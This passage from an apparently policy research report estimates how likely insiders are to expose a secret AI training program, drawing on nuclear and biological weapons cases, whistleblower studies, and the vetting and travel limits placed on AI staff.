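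Hall and Fuchs both acted mainly from political conviction. According to Soviet intelligence files, Hall said that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the atomic bomb, but that since other countries would have it anyway, the Soviet Union should at least keep up. Fuchs later accepted some money but claimed he did so only to prove his loyalty.

Two spies each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources helped because the Soviet scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and they worried that the Americans might have planted false information. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 copied the American design. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but the spies saved it time.

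Under the definition of exposure used here, the Manhattan Project was exposed years before the bombing of Hiroshima, because the Soviet government knew about it. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise. Germany and Japan apparently never learned how far the project had progressed, and the American public found out about it only when the US government announced it.

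The United States took much longer to discover the spies. American codebreakers found traces of Fuchs in Soviet cables in 1949, eight years after he began spying, and he confessed to British investigators in early 1950. The US government never prosecuted Hall, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. A program's leaders may therefore wrongly believe for years that they have kept a secret.

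### Fifteen hundred leaks

Most of the more than 1,500 leaks that the Army investigated during the Manhattan Project seem to have been careless talk rather than spying. Counterintelligence agents separately counted about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning not to do it again.

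If the project employed an average of 100,000 people between September 1943 and August 1945, agents investigated roughly one leak for every 130 person-years. That is about 1,800 times Grimes's disclosure rate. Yet Germany and Japan do not seem to have learned the project's purpose from any of those leaks, so the leak rate is a poor guide to the chance of exposure.

Counting deliberate spies gives a better estimate of how often witting insiders talk. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, a machinist called David Greenglass and an army technician called Oscar Seborer. If the laboratory had 2,000 workers for two and a half years, or 5,000 person-years, about 1 in 1,250 began spying each year. The employment figures leave out soldiers, who could have doubled the workforce and halved the rate to 1 in 2,500. For the earlier example of a two-year AI program with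 300 witting insiders, these rates give a 21% to 38% chance of exposure, compared with 0.25% at Grimes's rate.

Los Alamos was probably unusually prone to leaks. The Soviet Union was an American ally, communism attracted many young scientists, and the project was too rushed to be selective about physicists. The case is also famous because it leaked, so relying on it biases estimates of the risk upward. Still, its spies came from a group who mostly knew what they were working on, which makes it a closer match for an AI project's core team than the entire staff of the National Security Agency is.

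### Access, a way out and a listener

| Insider | Job | Time from joining the program to first disclosure | First outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Theoretical physicist | A few months | Soviet intelligence |
| Hall | Junior physicist | About nine months | Soviet intelligence |
| Vanunu | Technician | Almost ten years | A freelance journalist, then the *Sunday Times* |
| Chang | Deputy director | About 13 years | The CIA |
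| Kamel | Minister | About eight years | UN inspectors and Jordanian officials |

Jobs in the table range from technician to minister, and the junior people were no less useful. Hall was 19 when he gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb. Vanunu could describe Machon 2 floor by floor, but a finance minister who had approved its budget could not have. Kamel's rank frightened his government into talking, but inspectors learned more from the documents than from him. Similarly, an engineer in an AI program who can photograph the screens that track a training run may be able to prove more than the official who ordered the run.

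Being able to leave the country mattered most to people who openly broke with their government. Vanunu had the easiest exit, considering what security staff knew about him, because nobody stopped him from leaving Israel with his photographs. Fuchs and Hall only needed to meet a courier in private. Chang did not need to leave either while he was unsuspected, but he might never have agreed to help without the CIA's promise of protection. Closing the borders would make public whistleblowing much harder but would not necessarily stop recruited sources.

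All five also needed someone who could check their claims. The CIA had other intelligence to compare with Chang's, and Soviet scientists could compare Fuchs's information with Hall's. UN inspectors knew enough about Iraq to question Kamel in detail. Vanunu was in the worst position, because a newspaper had to find its own experts to check his story while Mossad was looking for him. Without his photographs, the checking might have taken even longer.

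Fuchs was a committed communist when he arrived and Hall already had strong political sympathies, and both talked in less than a year. The other three worked for eight years or more before changes in their views or circumstances turned them against their governments. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern is real, though, the disclosure rate isn't constant, and a two-year AI program would end before most people who turn against their government later were ready to talk. The main risk would come from recruits who were willing to talk from the start, and they may be easier to screen out.

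We can learn little from these cases about programs that nobody suspects. Vanunu and Chang supplied detail and proof about sites that foreign governments had been watching for years, and Kamel fled a country where inspectors were already working. Fuchs came closer to revealing something unknown, since he was among the first to tell the Soviet Union about Britain's bomb research, but the Soviets had other sources in London at about the same time. Perhaps the clearest example of an insider revealing something unknown is an Iraqi defector who told American officials in 1991 about uranium enrichment plants. Intelligence agencies had missed them, even though the United States had just fought a war against Iraq and bombed its known nuclear sites. But the plants were a hidden part of a program whose general aim was already known.

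Insiders may find it easier to expose a program that outsiders already suspect, because a foreign intelligence service knows whom to approach and can check their story against what it already knows. Chang could corroborate American intelligence only because the Americans had been collecting it since the 1970s. If an AI program were in an unremarkable building and satellites or chip records had given no earlier warning, an insider would have to persuade people who had never heard of the site.

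## Nuclear secrets that held, and what they say about size

A program's headcount is a poor guide to how long it will stay secret. Before 1991, Iraq had about 27,000 people working on nuclear weapons, and it hid its main method of making bomb fuel for around ten years. South Africa's program was perhaps a fiftieth of that size, yet a Soviet satellite spotted its test site about three years after the program began. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons organization with tens of thousands of staff for about 15 years. More insiders may still increase the risk of exposure, but other differences between these programs outweighed any such effect.

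### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It did both in secret, but by the 1980s most analysts inside and outside government assumed that the program existed, according to the preface to Robert Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the program for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993.

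Accounts differ even on when South Africa decided to build a nuclear deterrent. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that President F. W. de Klerk and the IAEA dated the decision to 1974, the head of the country's atomic energy corporation to 1977, and officials at Armscor, the state arms company, to 1978.

If the 1974 date is right, people connected with the program were talking within two years, and foreign analysts didn't believe them. In September 1976, the CIA noted that a division head at the Atomic Energy Board had said South Africa would have to make an atom bomb, and that other knowledgeable South Africans had made similar remarks. The CIA saw no convincing evidence of a weapons program and suspected that the remarks might be aimed at foreign audiences, according to declassified records collected in *U.S. Intelligence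 and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). Its doubt was reasonable, because the division head ran life sciences and may have known nothing about the bomb.

On 6 August 1977, the Soviet Union told President Carter that a satellite had found what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. An American satellite confirmed the finding. A South African naval officer spying for the Soviets also confirmed the preparations on the ground, according to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*. The officer was probably Dieter Gerhardt, who commanded a naval base near Cape Town. Gerhardt later told the Institute for Science and International Security that the Soviets had already shown the Americans evidence of the program in 1976.

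Western governments pressed South Africa not to test, and it closed the site. The South African government blamed the scientists' poor security and moved the weapons work to Armscor, which was much stricter. After that, foreign intelligence services learned little. Richelson describes a 1983 CIA report, almost certainly based on a human source, that contained no direct information about the program's work since August 1977. Kelley explains that a safety defect kept South Africa from finishing a usable bomb for most of the 1980s. The project's engineers knew this, but in 1984 CIA analysts believed the country had stockpiled parts for several devices.

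A foreign spy may have been in a position to expose South Africa's nuclear weapons program. The country's former spy chief says that a Polish intelligence officer worked at Armscor for nearly 15 years, and that South African intelligence watched him and fed him false information for the last four. The Wilson Center repeats this account without saying whether the officer ever had access to the nuclear work. The former chief also has an obvious interest in saying that his own service caught the spy and deceived him.

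South Africa's uranium stockpile eventually led to the exposure of its nuclear weapons program. When the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it had to declare hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but did not have to explain why it had made it. Inspectors became suspicious, and Western intelligence had told them about a building where South Africa had once tested a bomb core. Details of the inspections leaked to the press almost at once. The African National Congress then accused the government of hiding material, and de Klerk acknowledged the pressure when he announced the program in March 1993, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

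None of the program's own workers seems to have gone public before then, and there were not many of them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) says that the enrichment plant employed 250 people. If it still employed that many in 1989, the program's total workforce that year would have been around 500.

### Iraq

Foreign governments had suspected Iraq of wanting a bomb since at least 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Iraq says it decided to enrich uranium only after that attack, according to the Arms Control Association. Its scientists chose to use calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons, but most experts considered them obsolete.

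Inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq had declared, but the new plants were elsewhere. When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list contained only two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, including 16 main facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Allied aircraft never attacked a plant called Furat because planners thought it was an ordinary factory, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

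The Iraqi defector mentioned earlier revealed the calutrons soon after the war. In June, the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted American officials who were unhappy that the defection had become public. They feared that Iraq would watch its other nuclear scientists closely and make them harder to contact. Later that month, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the program in July.

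RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) gives slightly too much credit to a defector when it says that only the defector exposed Iraq's nuclear program, after intelligence services and the IAEA had missed most of it. Iraq had just lost a war, and the ceasefire let inspectors go where they wanted. Two years earlier, the IAEA would have had little power to check the same account. The account was also incomplete. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (September 1991) listed foreign-made calutron parts and machine tools for centrifuges that inspectors believed existed but still could not find, and Hussein Kamel's escape in 1995 revealed more.

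Foreigners had kept quiet too. Inspectors found European centrifuge technology in Iraq, so some people in Europe must have known at least part of what Iraq was buying. The physicist André Gsponer says he had worked out by 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons, but *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer 2001) dates his written report to 1995, four years after the calutron program became public. His account suggests that a specialist could have recognized the clues, but it is weak evidence that an intelligence service should have.

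### Syria and Iran

Very few Syrians knew about the reactor at Al Kibar. By most accounts, even senior military officers were unaware of it. Syria built a plain outer shell around the reactor to hide its shape and left the site without visible air defenses or heavy security, which would have attracted attention.

The United States had noticed dealings between Syria and North Korea's nuclear organizations years before it knew what they were for. American officials said in 2008 that suspicions about these dealings led them to search satellite pictures of eastern Syria, where they found an unexplained building in 2006. Construction had started in about 2001. They could not identify the building as a reactor until spring 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside it. Journalists later reported that Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's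 atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

If those reports are right, one of the few insiders at Al Kibar unintentionally exposed it by carrying the proof abroad, so keeping the group small did not protect the secret. The IAEA played no part in the discovery. Baker notes that the agency took several years after the bombing to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

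People still disagree about how Iran's enrichment plants were discovered. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group credited its own sources inside the country. Several journalists have since reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information, and American officials have said they already knew about the site. The group also said that Natanz would produce reactor fuel. Outside analysts had to work out from satellite pictures that it was an enrichment plant, which a well-placed insider would probably have known.

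Even if intelligence services already knew everything in the announcement, it gave the IAEA a public reason to ask questions, and inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare the plant because it had not brought any uranium there.

The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA in a letter four days earlier that it was building a second enrichment plant, apparently because it had learned that the secret was out. Iran says construction began in 2007, but satellite pictures suggest that work at the site began several years earlier. American officials said they had been following the site for several years, but they did not say whether anyone inside the program had helped. Natanz and Fordow therefore aren't clear evidence for or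 against exposure by insiders.

### Biopreparat

In 1974, two years after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat. It was officially a civilian organization and did make vaccines and drugs, as it claimed, but it also turned plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. By the late 1980s, it had roughly 30,000 staff at dozens of institutes and factories.

Western governments had good reason to be suspicious. In 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk after spores escaped from a military laboratory that was part of the same wider weapons effort. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible. Biopreparat stayed hidden for another ten years.

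Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He described the size of the organization and its work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a much broader account. Pasechnik's defection exposed the secret to the British and American governments, but the public learned most of the story years later.

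Junior staff often heard only a cover story, and few could travel abroad. But Pasechnik knew a great deal, and the state let him go to France to buy equipment. Alibek later said he had believed that the United States had its own secret program and that the Soviet work was a necessary answer. He changed his mind after touring American sites in late 1991. Workers who think they are defending their country against a cheating rival have little reason to report their own side.

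Iraq and Biopreparat give a rough idea of how rarely people talk in a police state. If both workforces had been at full size throughout, they would have accumulated

30,000 × 15 + 27,000 × 10 = 720,000 person-years

before the first known insiders gave them away. Two disclosures in that time is one per 360,000 person-years, a little below Grimes's rate of 1 in 244,000. Most of these workers probably didn't know the secret. If 5% of them did, which is only a guess, each witting insider had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of disclosing it in a year. For the earlier example of a two-year AI program with 300 witting insiders, that rate gives a risk of about 3%, compared with 21% to 38% at the rates implied by the Los Alamos spies.

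The true rate could be higher, since both workforces grew over time and foreign services may have had sources nobody has named. It could also be lower, because both secrets eventually came out.

### Headcount and years in hiding

The table counts the years until a foreign government learned that the program or plant existed, often long before the public did. It includes Israel's site at Dimona for comparison.

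| Program | Headcount | Years before discovery | Means of discovery | Part played by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona | 2,700 in the mid-1980s | About 2 | American officials noticed the construction site | None known at that stage |
| Iran, Natanz | No reliable figure | About 2 at most | Disputed | Possibly the opposition group's sources |
| South Africa | About 500 in 1989, probably fewer in 1977 | About 3 | Soviet satellite pictures of the test site | A naval officer outside the program confirmed the pictures |
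| Iran, Fordow | No reliable figure | A few at most | Western intelligence, by undisclosed means | Unknown |
| Syria, Al Kibar | No figure, but very few Syrians knew | 5 or 6 | Links to North Korea, satellite pictures, copied photographs | An official reportedly lost control of the photographs |
| Iraq, calutron plants | About 27,000 in the whole program | About 10 | A defector, then inspections | Gave the first good lead |
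| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | About 30,000 | About 15 | A defector | Gave the first full account |

The two largest programs stayed hidden longest, although a simple count of person-years would predict the opposite. Hiring more people doesn't make a secret safer, so a better explanation is that both programs looked like something ordinary. Furat resembled a factory, and Biopreparat's institutes looked like the pharmaceutical laboratories they partly were. By contrast, Dimona was a large, guarded construction site in a desert, and a nuclear test shaft is hard to mistake for anything else in a satellite image.

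Insiders supplied the first good lead only in the last two cases, where satellites had failed to reveal the programs for a decade or more. Insiders may therefore matter most for programs that look ordinary from outside, as a banned training job in a known data center would. But inspectors who depended on insiders in those two cases would have waited ten or 15 years.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that making bomb fuel is usually the visible part of a nuclear program, because it needs large plants or releases detectable emissions, while a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. South Africa fits this pattern well, since its government announced the enrichment plant and hid the bombs. Iraq fits less well, because everyone missed its large plants.

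### How often intelligence services were right

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared many years of American intelligence estimates of nuclear programs with what later became known about the programs. The conference version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of 25 states and finds that overestimates were the most common result, mainly for reasons connected with policy. They published a revised version in 2014. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery said in 2010 that nine of 16 programs had been overestimated, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. He thought that American warnings tended to follow policy, growing more ominous as relations worsened.

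One of Montgomery's examples soon looked wrong. He doubted the American claim that North Korea had a substantial uranium enrichment program, but in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a new plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. People checking old estimates can only compare them with what has come out so far, so a correct warning about a program that is still well hidden looks like an exaggeration.

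In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science publication, Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion about the direction of the errors. He reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He had used archives and declassification requests to compare American, British, and West and East German estimates from the Cold War. The American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong.

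The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery gave each country's program a single verdict, whereas Bollfrass's percentages are based on individual estimates, and one country can have dozens. An agency that was right about Sweden 20 times and wrong about Iraq once would score very well by Bollfrass's method.

The same issue affects a third study, by Nicholas Miller, who scored 199 American forecasts from 1957 to 1966 about which countries would seek nuclear weapons. He counted a forecast as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened, or less than even odds to something that didn't. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the share of correct forecasts rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. The total includes correct forecasts about Albania and Denmark, which are little evidence of an agency's ability to find a hidden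 plant.

Forecasting a nuclear weapons program is a different skill from detecting one. Nine of Miller's 11 forecasts about Israel were correct, yet in January 1961 a US intelligence committee wrote a post-mortem on why the United States had failed to detect Israel's program in time. One of the three forecasts about South Africa was correct, but all three were made before its weapons program began.

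Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about larger and more complex programs. Collecting more information about these programs did not seem to make up for the difficulty of understanding them. This counts against the idea that size exposes a program, but it doesn't refute it, because his scores measure whether analysts judged a program correctly. A large program can attract suspicion early, and analysts can still misjudge it for years. American intelligence knew in 1960 that Dimona existed, but was still guessing at the number of warheads when Vanunu spoke.

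Inspectors have a worse record than intelligence services at finding secret sites. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons despite having promised not to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the older inspection agreements, which concentrated on declared sites, inspectors missed secret work in six of them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. In the seventh, North Korea, they discovered that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The stronger agreements adopted after the Iraq case have hardly been tested, because few states under them have tried to build anything in secret.

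### The secrets missing from the record

Any list of discovered programs leaves out those that stayed secret. South Africa's program came fairly close to being one of them. If the country had diluted its weapon-grade uranium before joining the treaty, inspectors would have had much less reason for suspicion, and historians might still be debating whether it ever had a bomb.

The missing cases can hide the effect of size almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that small programs have a 2% chance of exposure each year, large ones have a 20% chance, and every program ends after five years. About 10% of the small programs and 67% of the large ones would be exposed, making exposure seven times as likely for a large program. But a historian who could see only the exposed programs would find that discovery came in year 3.0 on average for the small ones and year 2.6 for the large ones, so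 a column of years before discovery, like the one in the table, would make size look almost irrelevant.

Staying secret can also give a program time to grow. Iraq's program reached 27,000 people partly because nobody stopped it for ten years, whereas Israel bombed Al Kibar before the reactor needed a full operating staff. Programs that outsiders discover early therefore tend to be recorded as small. Staff figures from a program's last years, like South Africa's for 1989, are also misleading when the program was discovered much earlier.

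The states in the table also differed in how much they frightened their workers. Iraq and the Soviet Union could imprison or kill workers who talked and could stop most workers from leaving. Both ran very large programs, perhaps because they could rely on these controls. South Africa had a freer press, but it vetted its staff strictly and kept the weapons team small. If leaders who fear leaks hire fewer people, small programs will be concentrated where insiders are most likely to talk, and comparing large and small programs will understate how much size raises the risk of exposure.

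Outsiders also scrutinized some countries more than others. In the 1980s, the United States worried more about Iran than about Iraq, which was at war with Iran. By 2007, Israel and the United States were closely watching Syria's contacts with North Korea. Miller argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected, and civilian programs also employ a lot of people. A large nuclear workforce might therefore be correlated with exposure even if no worker ever revealed anything.

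States also choose whether to hide at all. Allison and Herzog describe some that stay within the law and keep their options open when detection looks likely, and others that build in secret when they think they can avoid being caught. The secret programs on record mostly belong to governments that expected to stay hidden, and a government that expected its workers to talk may never have started one.

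The fairest comparison would be between two secrets kept in the same country, in the same period and from the same watchers. South Africa comes close. Its government stopped hiding its enrichment project because officials thought too many people knew about it, but kept the much smaller bomb team officially secret until 1993. The number of people may not have been the only reason, since the enrichment plant was also much bigger and harder to hide from the air.

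## Whether AI staff would be more or less likely to talk

The formula multiplies headcount by the disclosure rate, so a secret AI team a tenth the size of a nuclear one is no less likely to be exposed if each member is ten times as likely to talk. AI researchers often worry about their own technology and can easily find work abroad, which should raise the disclosure rate. But a state can pick a small team for loyalty and watch it closely, which should lower the rate. Nobody has measured either effect.

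### Thirty whistleblowers

The best data on who reports wrongdoing, and why, come from Beri and Baker. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news articles. They left questions open when they couldn't answer them from these sources, so many of their results are ranges.

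At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Because people have an incentive to claim moral motives, Beri and Baker also compared other people's accounts. At least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Vanunu may similarly have been both morally indignant and angry about a layoff.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 people suffered retaliation. At least 20% lost their jobs unjustly, four received death threats, and a few, such as Chelsea Manning, went to prison. But nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and most of these people risked much less than Vanunu or Chang did.

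They also acted quickly, with at least 67% making their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If insiders in a secret AI program did the same, finishing in two years would protect the program much less. With a constant disclosure rate, a two-year program would have about a tenth as many expected disclosures as a 20-year program of the same size, but it would have at least two thirds as many if two thirds of the people who will ever talk do so in their first year.

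The pattern of fast reporting may not carry over to secret programs. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organization, so a first report often exposed nothing to outsiders. The delay is also measured from when the person discovers the wrongdoing, whereas people who join a secret program knowing its purpose have already decided they can live with it. Vanunu and Chang both worked for about a decade or more before they talked. An engineer who believed a training run was legal and then found out it wasn't seems more likely to report quickly.

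Beri and Baker put the median organization in the sample at about 38,000 employees, based on nine exact figures and 16 estimates. A disclosure rate calculated from this number would depend heavily on how many employees knew of the wrongdoing. Ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so one whistleblower in an organization of that size would mean one per 115,000 person-years. If only 100 of the employees knew, it would be one per 300 person-years.

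Neither number would be a real disclosure rate because the sample, like the one in Grimes's study, includes only secrets that were exposed. The calculation would give the same result whether whistleblowers exposed half of all such organizations or one in a thousand.

The median size is also poor evidence that large organizations leak more. They have more employees who might leak, their leaks make better news, and one of them, the NSA, accounts for three of the 30 cases. To learn what makes people talk, researchers would have to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. Beri and Baker collected some information on such colleagues but considered it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

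### Fear of the technology

Many people who build AI say it is dangerous. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks up to human extinction and asked AI companies not to punish staff who went public after internal channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. The letter pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. A treaty would make forbidden training runs illegal, so these laws would, at least on paper, protect staff who reported them.

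Others resigned. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, had left a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. Because he expected to lose so much money, his refusal is better evidence of willingness to speak out than a signature on a letter, but criticizing a former employer is very different from exposing a state secret.

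By late 2026 the worry seemed widespread. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and people who distrust their leaders have less reason to take a complaint to them first.

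If 12 of the article's sources were employees and the two companies had 10,000 staff between them, both of which are guesses, then about 1 in 830 employees talked to a single journalist. This very rough estimate is close to the yearly rate of 1 in 870 that would give a two-year program with 300 insiders even odds of exposure.

The match deserves only limited weight. The companies had already publicized results from unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the existence of such models was public knowledge. Some sources may have had permission to talk. An employee caught talking without permission would probably have lost their job, whereas someone in Iraq's nuclear program could have lost their life. At most, the article supports the conclusion that a fair number of worried AI staff will discuss internal matters with outsiders when the penalty is modest.

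Fear of AI can also keep people quiet. An engineer who thinks the technology is dangerous may be most afraid that a rival will build it first, much as Alibek believed the Soviet Union had to answer an American weapons program. The CIA article *Espionage in Our AI Future* predicts that intelligence officers will meet sources with quite different attitudes. Many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI. Some would respond to a traditional appeal to help the West beat China. Others consider that contest trivial compared with the risk to humanity, and would want to hear that only the United States will develop AI carefully.

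The program's own leaders can make the same kind of appeal by telling the team that the other side is already cheating. A team working in isolation would find this hard to check. The claim would be less convincing if inspections were going well and the rival's researchers had visibly moved on to other work.

The most worried researchers might never join a secret program. Scher expects that criminalizing frontier research would deter most researchers, and informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. A state that secretly ordered the work would presumably not prosecute its own staff, but some researchers would still refuse to break a treaty they agreed with. Those who accepted would probably have fewer doubts than the average AI researcher, so surveys or open letters from the whole field would overstate how willing the team was to talk.

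### Gossip and job offers

Much AI research grew out of universities, and many researchers are used to publishing their methods, sharing code and comparing results with friends at other companies. They also change jobs often, as the departures from DeepSeek's contributor lists suggest. Beri and Baker describe the industry as fairly tight-knit and cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on San Francisco's rumor mill. In such a community, people may gossip about a colleague because they can't find out what the colleague is working on.

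Few of the people who heard the Manhattan Project's careless leaks could have understood them. If an AI engineer at a party full of AI engineers complains about a failed run on 5,000 chips, someone who overhears is much more likely to ask whose chips they were.

A close community may also discourage deliberate reporting, because a whistleblower could lose most of their friends. Social pressure of this kind was a deterrent for between 47% and 77% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. All of them reported anyway, and the number of people who stayed silent because of it is unknown.

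AI researchers have unusually good job prospects if they leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few will get such an offer, but even an ordinary AI engineer can expect a better job abroad than a plutonium technician could. This should make defection more tempting. However, a state can also pay its AI staff very well, which gives them more to lose.

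Many researchers also know people in other countries. By one measure cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. A secret American program might have to turn away many of its best candidates because it couldn't complete their background checks. A Chinese program would probably include people whose classmates and co-authors work in California. An insider who wants to talk could go through one of these contacts instead of an embassy, much as Fuchs went through someone he knew.

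### Choosing and watching a small team

Because a small program needs few people, its leaders can reject anyone who seems risky, which helps a lot if they can identify the few people most likely to talk. Standard background checks in the United States can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Investigators review criminal records and finances, and may interview friends and relatives. If the checks took a year, they would use up half of a two-year program, unless the state had started before the treaty took effect.

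It's unclear how well vetting works. Scher notes that the CIA and NSA require all their personnel to take lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. Debts and foreign contacts are also much easier to find than moral doubts, which seem to matter more to whistleblowers. Snowden had a security clearance, and Dimona's security staff failed to act on what they knew about Vanunu.

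Strict vetting is also harder when talent is scarce. Suppose a country has 2,000 people with the right skills and 10% of them would willingly join a forbidden program. That is 200 people before any vetting, fewer than the 270 in the earlier example of a core team. The state could use a smaller team, train newcomers, or force people to take part, but those it forced would have a grudge from the start.

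Once the team is in place, the state can watch it. According to AI Frontiers, after Snowden's leaks the NSA began to monitor staff for unusual behavior and to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. At Los Alamos, scientists and their families lived on site, and the authorities restricted their contact with the outside world. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that top engineers would accept this today. He expects that if they were told to move to rural North Dakota, they would join a startup instead. A state could forbid them to leave, but it would then have to rely on resentful engineers.

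AI reduces the labor that surveillance requires. *Espionage in Our AI Future* explains that following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams of people, with vehicles and a lot of waiting. Software can now search camera footage and intercepted audio for signs of a meeting. The article adds that an officer could still leave a memory card inside a paper cup on the street, because no security service can investigate every cup dropped in a city. It can, however, investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects.

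The same reasoning favors a state with a small secret team, since it can check everyone the insiders meet. Recruited sources should therefore be rarer, or at least report less often. A person who sends one message and never contacts a foreigner again would be harder to catch.

Penalties in a state program would be far more severe than at a company. Prison is the mildest outcome for a source who gets caught, according to the same CIA article. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, even though most of those whistleblowers faced nothing worse than losing their careers. The threat of execution presumably silences more people than the threat of dismissal, but no study shows how many more.

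A secret training run can also look like ordinary work, because its code and charts would be much the same as those of a legal run. Engineers who wrongly believe that the inspectors know about the run see no violation to report, which keeps the disclosure rate low until they learn the truth.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

China already restricts the travel of some AI researchers, even though it has no treaty-violating program to hide. In early 2025, the authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress. Soon afterwards, NDTV relayed a report that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of key research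 staff. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was responsible, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected.

The restrictions became more formal in 2026. Some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May syndicated by ThePrint. The government selects people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer, so the restrictions cover researchers as well as founders and executives.

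China's new rules on leaving and entering the country took effect on 15 September. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) says they bar citizens whom the authorities consider a potential threat to technology security from leaving. The details it gives are narrower and cover people who break export controls or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. That narrower scope may do little to limit officials in practice. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore pointed out that officials can define such offenses vaguely and adjust them easily.

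Later that month, the restrictions were extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. These relatives need approval even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. It was not clear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list.

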